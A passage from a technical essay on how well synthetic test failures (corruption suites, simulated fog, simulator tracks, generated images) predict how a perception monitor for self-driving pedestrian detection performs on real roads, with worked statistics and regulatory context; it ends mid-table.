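A partial correlation shows how much this could matter. Let r_SR be the correlation between synthetic and real scores, and let r_SA and r_RA be the correlations of each with clean accuracy. The correlation that remains after removing the effect of clean accuracy is

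$$r_{SR\cdot A} = \frac{r_{SR} - r_{SA}\,r_{RA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SA}^2)(1-r_{RA}^2)}}$$

With an r_SR of 0.759, the partial correlation would be only 0.13 if clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with both scores, but 0.62 if it had a correlation of 0.6 with both. We therefore can't tell from r_SR alone whether the corruptions add any information to clean accuracy.

The choice of measure seems to matter even when the suite and the natural shift are the same. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) also compared ImageNet-C with ImageNetV2, but used the plain drop in accuracy instead of effective robustness. It found a correlation of 0.857 across 21 networks, while Taori and colleagues found 0.24. The two studies used different sets of networks, so the measure may not explain the whole gap.

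Laugros and colleagues say they checked that the networks had comparable clean accuracy. But their set runs from ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101, and Hendrycks and Dietterich measured clean error rates of 30.2% and 21.0% for networks of these two types. Clean accuracy could therefore still account for part of the 0.857.

The tasks and shifts also differ. Taori and colleagues classified ordinary photographs, while Agnihotri and colleagues labelled street scenes in the kinds of weather that several corruptions imitate. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness to a corruption carries over to a natural shift when the two are perceptually similar. They measure similarity using a network's features, so simulated snow that looks wrong to a person could still count as similar. Their suggestion would fit both results, but they didn't test it on natural shifts.

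Both results can therefore be right. A car maker that knows nothing else about five networks could reasonably choose among them by their scores on corrupted street scenes. If it already knows their accuracy on clean images, those scores may add little.

### Choosing more predictive corruptions

Laugros and colleagues also investigated which sets of corruptions best predict natural shifts. They measured how much each pair of 40 corruptions overlapped by training a network on one and checking how much more robust it became to the other. They then sorted the corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. The accuracy drops that two corruptions caused across the 21 networks had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different categories.

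Next they drew random sets of corruptions and compared each with five natural test sets. Sets of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.668 with the natural shifts when they came from two categories, and 0.716 when they came from all six. With three corruptions from each category, the average rose to 0.748, compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C. For sets of 12, the average fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as the number of corruptions per category became more uneven.

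These gains are modest. Laugros and colleagues also used the same 21 networks and five natural test sets both to identify the useful properties and to compare their corruption sets with ImageNet-C, so the advantage may be smaller on other networks and test sets. On ImageNetV2, their best corruption sets did worse than ImageNet-C (0.785 against 0.857).

A balanced set makes sense for a developer who wants to rank networks without knowing which shift will occur. Even if the set ranks networks well, a coverage figure needs weights that match how often each type of failure occurs.

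### Correlation and level

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose five networks have these accuracies:

| Network | Synthetic fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 45% |
| C | 70% | 50% |
| D | 75% | 55% |
| E | 80% | 60% |

The correlation is exactly 1, and accuracy in synthetic fog ranks the five networks correctly, but it overstates each network's accuracy in real fog by 20 points. The correlation would also be 1 if each network were half as accurate in real fog as in synthetic fog, and the gap would then differ between networks.

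Taori and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they compared networks' accuracy on the original ImageNet test images with their accuracy on ImageNetV2. Across 78 standard networks, accuracy on the original images predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, yet every network was less accurate on ImageNetV2. A network trained on 300 million additional images did better on ImageNetV2 than its original accuracy predicted, but its accuracy still fell by 7.5 percentage points.

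A developer could remove the average gap between synthetic and real scores by adjusting the corruption severity, but this requires real scores. The chosen severity might also be wrong for another network or another kind of weather.

These studies all measured how well networks perform, and none measured how many of their failures a monitor catches. Even if monitors' detection rates on corrupted images correlated perfectly with their rates on the road, the supplier's monitor could catch 97% of dangerous failures in the first setting and only 77% in the second. It would then miss 23% of dangerous failures on the road, nearly eight times the 3% the car maker expected.

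## Simulated weather compared with real weather

Real fog hides a distant pedestrian more than a near one. The fog that a corruption suite adds to images ignores distance, which may be one reason networks' scores on it poorly predicted their scores in real fog. A simulator can reproduce this effect of distance if it has the distance to every part of the scene. Engineers either add computed fog to existing photographs or build the road, the car and the weather together in a virtual world. Both methods follow the physics more closely than a corruption suite does, so a supplier might expect a monitor's detection rate in simulated weather to better predict its rate on the road.

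### The fog equation

Fog scatters away some of the light that travels from a pedestrian to the camera, and it scatters daylight from elsewhere into the camera. The standard equation adds these two effects for each pixel:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here J is the brightness of the pixel in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and I is the brightness that reaches the camera. The transmission, t, is the share of the object's light that gets through the fog. It decreases as the distance d increases, and does so faster in thicker fog, which has a larger β.

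Engineers usually calculate β from the visibility, the distance at which an object keeps a small, fixed share of its contrast. If that share is 2% and the visibility is 100 metres, then e^(−100β) = 0.02, so β is about 0.039 per metre. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, t is e^(−0.039 × 50), so the pedestrian keeps about 14% of the original contrast.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 0.2, the wall just behind it 0.6, and the fog 0.8. In clear air the coat and the wall differ by 0.4. In the fog the coat rises to 0.715 and the wall to 0.772, so the difference shrinks to 0.057.

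The 2% threshold is only one convention. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) uses 5%, which gives a β of about 0.030 per metre for the same visibility and leaves the pedestrian with 22% of the contrast. If a supplier reports testing a monitor at 100 metres' visibility, the car maker therefore needs to ask which threshold the supplier used.

Simulators treat LiDAR, which times the echoes of laser pulses, somewhat differently. Each pulse crosses the fog twice, so if the fog in the first example weakens laser light as much as visible light, an echo from the pedestrian at 50 metres keeps only about 2% of its power. The droplets also reflect part of the pulse back to the sensor. Clear2Fog, Mohamed and Huang's simulation program, compares the two echoes for every point in a clear-weather scan. If the object's echo is stronger, the program leaves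 the point in place and lowers its intensity. Otherwise, it moves the point closer to the sensor, where it looks like an object that isn't there.

When a monitor checks the camera against the LiDAR, a lost echo removes the evidence that the camera has missed someone, and a phantom point can set off a false alarm.

### What the equation leaves out

In its simplest form, the equation assumes even fog, a single brightness for the fog and a perfect camera. It leaves out several things that a car meets in real bad weather:

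- Drops on the lens: a drop blurs one patch of the image and stays there while the road moves past. A monitor that scores the whole image may hardly react, even if the patch covers a pedestrian.
- Spray: a lorry on a wet road can throw up a cloud within a second. A monitor that averages its score over many frames may react too late.
- Glare: headlights and street lamps light up the fog around them. A test in grey daytime fog contains none of these halos, so it can't show how the monitor responds to them.
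- Camera exposure: a camera adjusts to the bright fog in front of it, but a simulated image starts from a photograph with settings for clear air. This can change activations throughout the network, and with them the score of a monitor that measures distance from the training data.
- Uneven fog: a bank of fog can hide one pedestrian in an otherwise clear picture. Some programs vary the density at random to imitate this.
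- Different traffic: Mohamed and Huang note that fog typically means fewer vehicles and pedestrians on the streets. A simulated image keeps the crowd from the clear day.

Different traffic changes how often each kind of failure occurs, so leaving it out gives the wrong proportions of failures. The other omissions mainly affect how easy a given failure is to detect.

The equation also gets camera noise wrong. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *SynFog*, show that noise in real photographs becomes more prominent as the fog thickens. The equation makes noise fainter, because it multiplies the whole photograph by t, including the noise. A real sensor adds its noise after the light has passed through the fog. If the noise is 0.02 on the brightness scale, it is a twentieth of the difference between the coat and the wall in clear air, but about a third in real fog. In the simulated image it is still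 a twentieth, so a detector might find the pedestrian there but miss the same person in real fog of equal density.

Simulated fog can also produce failures that no camera could have avoided. Clear2Fog's images keep the labels from the clear photographs, however thick the added fog is. At a visibility of 50 metres, the thickest fog in its main training set, the coat and the wall at a distance of 100 metres would differ by about a quarter of one brightness level out of 256. The detector can't find this pedestrian, but its empty output counts as a miss because the pedestrian is still labelled. A monitor that only responds to dense fog will catch such misses easily, which raises its detection rate. Yang and Wang avoided the problem in their simulator tests by counting only pedestrians within 30 metres.

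### Realistic images and detectors trained on them

Mohamed and Huang showed 20 clear photographs to each of 22 people without special expertise. Beside each photograph were two synthetic foggy versions with the same visibility, one from Clear2Fog and one from an older collection called Multifog KITTI. The participants chose Clear2Fog's version as the more realistic in 92.95% of the 440 comparisons. This is good evidence that Clear2Fog's images look more realistic than the older ones, but nobody compared them with photographs of real fog.

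Mohamed and Huang then trained detectors on 270,000 driving images, either clear or with simulated fog, and ran them on 1,140 photographs of real fog from a collection called Seeing Through Fog. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most objects and draws few wrong boxes:

| Training images | Score in simulated fog (visibility 150 m) | Score in real fog |
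|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.264 | 0.065 |
| Simulated fog, 150 m | 0.319 | 0.063 |
| Simulated fog, 50 to 300 m | 0.319 | 0.059 |

Training on simulated fog clearly helped in simulated fog, but in real fog the detector trained on clear images did slightly better than the other two. Results were much the same with the older simulated images, Multifog KITTI. A detector trained on them scored 0.060 in real fog, as did one trained on the clear photographs they were made from.

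All of these scores in real fog are very low. A detector that learned from roughly 800 of the real foggy photographs scored 0.255 on a held-out part of the collection, so real fog isn't the main obstacle. The Seeing Through Fog photographs were taken in a different region than the training images, probably with different cameras, and these differences may have hidden any benefit from the simulated fog.

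Simulated fog was a little more useful when a detector was trained on it before being trained on real fog. At the standard learning rate, training first on Clear2Fog's images lowered the detector's final score from 0.255 to between 0.245 and 0.249. With a learning rate ten times higher, the score rose to between 0.257 and 0.261.

People preferred Clear2Fog's images, but these were no better for training detectors. Mohamed and Huang applied both methods to the same photographs with the same distance estimates, so that only the colour and brightness of the fog differed. After further training on real fog, detectors trained on the older method's images scored 0.279, and those trained on Clear2Fog's scored at most 0.272. This gap is well within the variation between training runs. They suggest that people judge the overall colour and consistency of a scene, while detectors learn the features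 of particular objects.

This evidence is indirect because it concerns how much a detector learns from simulated fog, not how many of the detector's failures a monitor catches. Even if simulated images are poor training material, a monitor could still catch the misses they produce about as often as it catches real ones. But the supplier can't assume this just because the images look convincing.

### Fog in a glass box

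Xie and colleagues tried to remove several of the equation's weaknesses. Their program simulates light bouncing between lamps, objects and fog droplets in a virtual scene. It then models how a phone camera would record the scene, including the effects of the lens and sensor noise. They used the program to make SynFog, which contains 500 driving scenes with visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, both in daylight alone and with street lamps and headlights added.

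Xie and colleagues also compared the program with real fog. They built a glass box 1.5 metres long and half a metre wide and high, lined it with black cloth, lit it with light bars and filled it with water mist. A laser measured the density while a phone photographed a chart of 24 colours every second as the mist cleared. They then simulated the box at the same densities. As the fog thickened, the colours in their simulation changed in the same way as those in the photographs, but the colours from the standard equation did not.

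This tests realism more directly than asking people which image they prefer. However, an equation with a single fog brightness is likely to do badly in a dark box with several lamps. The mist also had to be far denser than fog on a road, because hiding a chart at most 1.5 metres away requires a visibility of roughly 1.5 metres. The lowest visibility in SynFog's driving scenes is 150 metres, at which 1.5 metres of fog would remove only about 3% of the chart's light. The test supports the program's treatment of light and colour, but it included no pedestrian, detector or monitor.

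Xie and colleagues did use a detector in another experiment. They trained networks to remove fog from images, applied them to photographs of real fog and ran a standard detector on the results. On photographs from Zurich, the detector scored 69.7% when one of these networks was trained on SynFog, and 59.7% when it was trained on the same scenes with fog from the standard equation. On Seeing Through Fog, the collection that Mohamed and Huang used, the detector scored 55.3% in both cases.

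Simulating sensor noise made a smaller difference. With a different fog-removal network, leaving the noise out of the simulation lowered the detector's score by 2.0 points on the Zurich photographs and 0.8 points on Seeing Through Fog. More accurate physics therefore seems to help with some real images and make little difference with others. A developer would have to repeat these comparisons with the monitor's own alarms to find out which details affect its detection rate.

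### The same failures on a virtual and a physical track

A full driving simulator lets engineers see whether a network's wrong output makes the car leave the road. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared such a simulator with a physical car at one-sixteenth scale. The car drove around an 11-metre indoor track, and the simulator contained a copy of the car, its camera and the track. They trained three types of steering network, each once on virtual images and once on real ones, and all six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the road.

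They then degraded the camera images with 19 standard corruptions at five severities. With three types of network, this gave 285 settings, and each car drove one lap in every setting. The program added the corruptions digitally on the physical car too, so the experiment doesn't compare simulated fog with real fog. It tests whether the same painted-on fog causes the same failure on a virtual track and a real one. A run counted as a failure if the car left the road, even briefly:

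| Type of corruption | Settings | Failures in the simulator | Failures on the physical track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Reduced image quality | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| All | 285 | 197 | 206 |

The overall failure rates are close, at 69% in the simulator and 72% on the physical track. For weather, though, the agreement is not very informative, because nearly every setting made both cars fail. The biggest gap is for changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, at 60% in the simulator and 84% on the physical track.

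Similar totals can also be made up of different failures. Stocco and colleagues found that the physical car failed in 25 of the 86 settings in which the virtual car completed its lap without a failure. They also scored each run by how badly and how early the car left the road. The scores matched in 165 of the 285 settings, the physical car did worse in 76, and the virtual car did worse in 44.

Some of this disagreement may not come from the simulator. Each setting was tested with one lap, so chance could decide a close case, and the two cars used networks trained on different images. Repeating the physical car's laps would show how often its results change from one lap to the next under the same setting, which is the right baseline for judging the simulator.

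A simulator can also exaggerate failures. Stocco and colleagues tested 36 settings with adversarial perturbations, small changes to the image that an attacker calculates to make a network fail. The virtual car did worse in 16 of them and the physical car in none. A single correction factor for the simulator would therefore be wrong for at least one of the two kinds of failure.

Stocco and colleagues also measured the network's uncertainty, which a monitor could use as a signal. They ran a network several times on the same image with some neurons switched off at random, and measured the spread of the steering angles. In normal driving, uncertainty was higher on the physical car than in the simulator, although the difference ranged from negligible to large across the three types of network. A developer who sets an alarm threshold in a simulator may therefore get more false alarms on the road.

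The signal still had some predictive value. Among the 86 settings without a failure in the simulator, simulated uncertainty was high in 21 of the 25 where the physical car failed and 21 of the 61 where it succeeded. For a monitor, this would be a detection rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 34%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 64% to 95%, and the signal predicted the outcome of whole laps instead of raising an alarm during the drive.

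### What vehicle rules ask of simulation tools

Car makers would like simulation to replace more of their physical tests. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) compares real and virtual tests of driver assistance features, with the goal of fully virtual approval. Regulators accept simulation as evidence, but they expect a manufacturer to show why its tools can be trusted, which they call a credibility assessment.

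The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. The rules don't cover assisted driving, but the separate UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, available from EUR-Lex, has its own annex on the credibility of virtual tools.

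rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a simulation company's account of the draft global rules, lists what manufacturers must document. This includes the tool's scope, limitations and assumptions, its sources of uncertainty and estimates of numerical error. They must also explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results. A proposed amendment of 10 June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, likewise requires them to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

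For the pedestrian monitor, such a document might state that the simulator covers uniform daytime fog with a visibility of 50 to 300 metres, but doesn't model drops on the lens, spray or glare. The supplier could then use simulator results as evidence of how the monitor performs in daytime fog, but not on a wet night with oncoming headlights. If the monitor caught 97% of failures in simulated fog and 80% in a small set of real foggy drives, the supplier would have to explain the difference.

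The rules leave much of the judgment to the people who assess this evidence. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria. A guidance document will explain how to apply the rules, and its draft covers how to assess the credibility of simulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum planned to discuss the document in November 2026 and vote on it in March 2027.

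Regulators are also considering virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other UN vehicle regulations. Britain and the European Commission have proposed a method based on the new rules for automated driving. After a workshop on the proposal, GlobalAutoRegs still listed credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the open issues. Manufacturers therefore have no agreed figure yet for how closely a simulator must match a physical test under this proposal.

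## Validity and selection of generated edge cases

A corruption suite or a fog simulator applies conditions that an engineer chose in advance. To find failures that nobody anticipated, developers can use a program that alters or generates inputs until the network gets one wrong. Such a program can produce hundreds of failures, but it usually counts a failure whenever the network's answer differs from the one expected for the original input. Before a supplier evaluates a monitor on these cases, someone has to check that they are real failures and that the program's selection method hasn't made them unusually easy or hard to detect.

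### Searching for inputs that cause errors

Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021), in *DEEPMETIS*, describe a search for inputs that expose mutants. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it works like this:

1. Take a training image that the original network reads correctly and convert the digit into curves with a few control points.
2. Move one control point slightly and turn the curves back into an image.
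3. Run the image on five separately trained copies of the mutant. A copy that still reads the digit correctly scores its confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any other. A copy that gets it wrong scores −1. The search tries to make the sum as low as possible.
4. Measure how far the image is from the nearest one already saved, and favour images that are far away, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same error.
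5. Save the image if the original network reads it correctly and at least one copy of the mutant doesn't.
6. Start the next round from the best images, replace some of the worst with fresh ones, and continue for 1,000 rounds.

Adding an average of 19 new images per mutant raised the average mutation score on digits from 2% to 89%. The starting score was low because Riccio and colleagues had deliberately weakened the test set by removing every image on which the network was less than fully confident. The complete test set already scored 100%.

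Riccio and colleagues also left out one mutant at a time and tried to kill it with inputs generated for the others. This worked in 82% of runs across the digit network and a second network that estimates where an eye is looking. The left-out mutants stood in for unknown real faults because the researchers knew of no public collection of reproducible real faults. The 82% therefore measures how well tests for some artificial faults expose other artificial faults.

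A supplier can't use these images directly to measure a monitor's coverage. The original network is correct on every saved image, so a monitor running on it has no failures to catch and can only raise false alarms. The supplier would have to run the monitor on the mutants or, as most generators do, search for inputs that make the original network fail.

### Image generators and world models

Handwritten digits are easy to describe with curves, but more complex images such as street scenes are not, so developers often search the inputs of a generative model instead. The model turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, and small changes to the numbers can alter the pose, colour or background. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) applies the same search to three kinds of generator, including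 diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step. The search changes the latent vector until the classifier is more confident in some other answer than in the expected one.

Some newer tools search for a failure the tester has chosen, so the tester also determines the mix of failures. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) introduces HyNeA, which adjusts a small control network separately for each test case until the diffusion model generates an image that causes the chosen error. In experiments on classification and object detection, HyNeA found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than existing methods in about the same time.

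Learned world models can generate whole drives. Waymo (2026) announced one for its robotaxis, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces camera and LiDAR data. In one example, the simulation follows a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and then continues with generated images. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* mentions encounters with elephants and tornadoes, which would be nearly impossible to film in large numbers. According to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), the model is meant to train the driving software on edge cases.

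Waymo calls the scenes from its world model hyper-realistic, but even if they resemble real footage, a detector and its monitor could behave differently on them. A developer could test this by recreating recorded drives in the world model, with the same people in the same places, and running the detector and monitor on both versions. The comparison would show whether the detector misses the same pedestrians and whether the monitor raises the same alarms. This test works only for scenes that somebody has recorded. Scenes such as an elephant on the road are worth generating because real footage of them is scarce, which also leaves little to compare them with.

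A tested system's answers can also be harder to check on generated images than in a conventional simulator, where the program places each pedestrian and so has a record of their positions. A model that generates a street scene from a text prompt may not provide these positions, in which case a person or another network has to label the images.

### Whether the label still holds

Generated images can have the same labelling problem as images with very thick simulated fog. If a search blends a pedestrian into the wall behind until nobody could see the person, a program that keeps the original label will still count a missed detection as an error.

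Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often generated images are invalid or no longer match their original label. They ran five generators on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and ImageNet pictures. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task, and the four that could handle ImageNet produced 20 each for it. They called an image valid if people could confidently assign it to one of the task's classes, and preserved if people still gave it the original label. Two of 220 paid assessors judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella discarded an image if its two assessors disagreed about validity.

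Most images were recognisable, but many no longer matched their original label. On house numbers, an average of only 38% of the valid images kept their original label across the five tools. 90% of the images from one tool, Sinvad, were valid there, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original digit, so a network that classifies one of the others as a different digit may well be correct.

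Newer generators still have this problem. Maryam and colleagues used 364 assessors in a similar way. These are their results for the diffusion model with the larger of two step sizes:

| Task | Misclassified images | Confirmed as valid | Confirmed as valid with the original label | Share of misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
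| Small photographs in ten classes | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 | 53% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Across three generators, five tasks and two step sizes, the searches reported 1,819 misclassifications, and the assessors confirmed 634 (35%). The true share may be somewhat higher, because images on which two assessors disagreed count as unconfirmed. The diffusion model did much better on detailed photographs than on digits, which is encouraging for street scenes, but its results for teddy bears and pizza differ widely even though both come from ImageNet.

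Invalid failures can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a search reports 100 failures, of which 35 are real, and the monitor flags 20 of the real ones and 60 of the other 65. Its measured detection rate would be 80%, although it caught only 57% of the real failures. Many of the 60 other flags may be false alarms on correct outputs.

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) uses another AI model as a judge to check generated failures in models that answer questions about pictures. The judge is given the original picture, question and answer, and decides whether the altered version should still have the same answer before it is shown the tested model's response. It then decides whether the tested model was wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of the candidate failures, and human labels agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of those confirmations. The judge therefore removes many invalid failures, but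 some remain.

Checking each edit separately isn't enough when a program combines them. Duan and colleagues point out that two edits that are harmless on their own can together change the right answer. In their tests, the full check rejected 22.5% of the candidate failures with edits to both the picture and the question.

They also noticed that passing a picture through their image generator can change colours, the number of objects or written text, even without a deliberate edit, so they compared each altered picture with a regenerated copy of the original. Anyone testing a monitor could use the same control. If the monitor often raises an alarm on regenerated pictures that the detector handles correctly, it is probably reacting to traces of the generator.

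### Recognisable images that would not occur

Riccio and Tonella separate validity from realism because an image can keep its label and still show something that would not occur in real use. For example, people may recognise the dog in a heavily edited photograph that looks nothing like a real one. DLFuzz, a tool that makes small changes to individual pixels, had the best results on handwritten digits, where all its images were valid and 99% kept their labels. But Riccio and Tonella note that such changes are unlikely in the field unless the camera malfunctions, and consider them more useful for testing security.

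Automatic validators don't reliably identify valid images either. Riccio and Tonella tested two that compress and reconstruct an image, then reject it if the reconstruction is poor. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images overall. On ImageNet, they accepted every image, although people judged only 60% of those from the tool Sinvad to be valid. On house numbers, they rejected nearly all the black-and-white images from another tool, DeepJanus, but people judged 61% of these valid.

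These validators measure whether an image resembles the training data, as many monitors do. One of the two, SelfOracle, began as an anomaly detector for self-driving cars. If a supplier removes every generated image that such a validator rejects, the test set loses many of the failures that a similar monitor would catch, and the measured detection rate falls. Without the filter, the set may contain many strange images that the monitor flags easily, which raises the rate. Human checks avoid this circularity but take longer.

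Riccio and Tonella cite their own earlier finding that failures generated for a high-quality network are more likely to be invalid than those generated for a poor one. A good network gets most ordinary inputs right, so the search has to distort them more to find an error. A released pedestrian detector should be a good network, so its supplier has particular reason to check generated failures by hand.

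### Images selected because a network failed

Selection can distort a test even when every image is a real photograph with the right label. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only labelled photographs from Flickr and other sites that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified.

Taori and colleagues plotted networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Above the bend, each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. On datasets that were not filtered as ImageNet-A was, accuracy initially dropped less, but more accurate networks closed the gap slowly.

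The same thing happened with a language test called Swag, whose creators had also filtered out questions that existing models could answer. When Swag was published, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model called BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues conclude that filtering against a model can produce a test that is hard only for the models of its time.

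An invented example shows how this affects monitors. Every detector fails on 500 of 10,000 street images, and each also fails by chance on 5% of the other 9,500. Detector A therefore fails on 975 images, which a developer saves as a test set. Detector B, which is equally good, fails on the 500 hard images and about 24 of the other 475. It gets 46% of the saved images right, while A gets none.

Suppose the car maker replaces A with B and uses a third detector of the same quality as a monitor, which raises an alarm when it finds someone B has missed. On all 10,000 images, the monitor catches about 46% of B's failures. It looks almost useless on the old test set of saved images, where it catches about 4%, because nearly all of B's failures there are ones that every detector makes.

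Coverage is a share of failures, so selecting failures is not in itself a mistake. A developer who drew a fair sample of real driving and kept every frame on which the released detector failed would have the right set. The set becomes biased if the images come from an unrepresentative source, if the developer uses a different network to choose which to keep, or if the filter uses something besides the error.

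For monitors, the most important example of selection bias is selection by confidence. Suppose a detector labels pedestrians as other objects in 1,000 natural failures, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the confidence is below 0.7. If 600 of the errors are below that threshold, the monitor catches 60% of the failures. If a developer who wants striking examples keeps only the errors with confidence above 0.8, the monitor catches none of them. Its false alarm rate on correct outputs stays the same, so it does worse on the selected errors than an alarm that goes off at random at that rate.

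A search that stops at the first error tends to have the opposite effect. The search that Maryam and colleagues used ends as soon as another answer overtakes the expected one. Many of the errors it finds are therefore probably narrow ones with low confidence, especially when the steps are small. If every error had a confidence below 0.7, the same monitor would catch 100% of them. The supplier could therefore report a catch rate anywhere from 0% to 100% without changing the monitor, depending on when the search stops and which errors the developer keeps.

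This affects monitors that use other signals less, but it can still affect them. Similar networks may share the errors that a network makes with high confidence, so a filter on confidence can also lower the score of a monitor that compares two networks. A supplier should at least report the distribution of confidence in its generated failures beside the distribution in any natural failures it has.

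### Checking a catalogue against recorded failures

A developer can test any catalogue of generated edge cases against failures that happen after it is compiled. The developer saves a dated copy and collects the failures later recorded in use. Someone who didn't build the catalogue then decides whether it contains a match for each failure. If 18 of 30 failures have a match, the catalogue's estimated coverage is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 41% to 77%.

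The rule for matching generated failures to real ones has to be fixed beforehand, because a loose rule can make almost any catalogue look complete. A rule that only requires that the car fails to stop would match a large share of all driving failures. Requiring the same street and the same coat would be too strict to produce any matches. A reasonable rule might require the same kind of road user, the same kind of situation and the same wrong output.

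In late 2025, Waymo recalled its robotaxi software because the cars could drive past stopped school buses. American traffic law requires drivers to stop for a bus that is letting children on or off, so an engineer could find this situation by reading the law. A catalogue would match this failure only if it included a car wrongly driving past a stopped school bus with its signals on. A picture of a school bus wouldn't be enough.

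The examples from Waymo's world model fail this check, because an elephant, a tornado and a vehicle going the wrong way are all different situations from a stopped school bus. They show how easily a collection of spectacular scenes can leave out an everyday one. But they are illustrations from an announcement made after the recall, so they can't show what Waymo's test catalogue contained beforehand. A fair test would need the list of scenarios Waymo used before the first of these incidents.

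Even a match may not show what a monitor covers, because the same event can have different causes. The perception network might miss the bus or its signals, or it might detect both correctly while the planning software keeps the car going. A monitor that checks perception could catch the first error but not the second. The developer therefore has to save the network's outputs and the monitor's score with each recorded failure, as well as a description of what the car did.

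The check also depends on which failures get recorded. Other drivers and parents notice when a car passes a stopped school bus, but nobody may notice when a detector misses a pedestrian who was never in the car's path. A catalogue can therefore match every reported incident and still lack the unnoticed misses that a monitor is meant to catch.

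## How monitors perform on synthetic and on natural failures

The supplier's 97% overstates the monitor's coverage on the road if synthetic failures are generally easier to detect than natural ones. A direct test would use the released pedestrian detector and its monitor, both unchanged. The tester would set the alarm threshold so that the monitor raises an alarm on, say, 5% of correct outputs in ordinary driving, then measure what share of natural and of synthetic failures it catches. Both sets need the same threshold for the results to be comparable. With about 115 failures of each kind, the tester would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 97% to 87%.

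One suitable measure is the share of invalid inputs that a monitor rejects when its threshold accepts 95% of the valid ones. Ferreira and colleagues list it among the common measures in their survey of perception monitors, but they also liken the way researchers build test sets to fault injection. Researchers combine two image collections with different classes, add artificial corruption to photographs, change the weather in a simulator or compute an attack on the network. Most published scores therefore describe performance on failures that researchers created deliberately. Each study below meets only part of the standard for a direct test.

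### Detecting unfamiliar images and detecting errors

A monitor scores well at out-of-distribution detection by flagging unfamiliar images, whether or not the network gets them wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) compared this task with detecting the network's actual errors, which they call out-of-model-scope detection.

A monitor can be good at detecting unfamiliar images and still be bad at detecting a classifier's errors. In one example, a classifier was right on 93.7% of the ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a brightness factor of 2, it was still right on 80.4%, so a monitor that flagged every brightened image would mostly raise false alarms. The classifier was also wrong on 6.3% of the ordinary images, and a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images isn't designed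 to catch those errors.

Guérin and colleagues used three collections of ordinary images: CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 with 100 classes, and photographs of house numbers. They paired each with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained classes the network didn't know, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained images altered by adversarial attacks. With two networks, this gave 54 combinations.

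The experiments first simulated a monitor that detects unfamiliar images perfectly, which was possible because the source of every image was known. In the 18 combinations with unknown classes, this monitor caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse on corrupted images and attacks, where it also raised many of its alarms on correct outputs.

The perfect detector's share of errors caught combines two rates. By construction, it catches 100% of the errors on unfamiliar images and none of the errors on ordinary images, where it also raises no false alarms. If such a monitor existed, a supplier could truthfully report that it caught every synthetic failure, even though it would miss every natural failure in the ordinary test set.

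The combined share depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Let u be their share of all images, e_u the network's error rate on them, and e_o its error rate on ordinary images. The perfect detector then catches this share of all errors:

$$\frac{u\,e_u}{u\,e_u + (1-u)\,e_o}$$

The table applies the formula to the CIFAR-10 accuracies above and to those at higher brightness:

| Unfamiliar images | Network's error rate on them | Errors caught if half of all images are unfamiliar | Errors caught if 1% are unfamiliar |
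|---|---|---|---|
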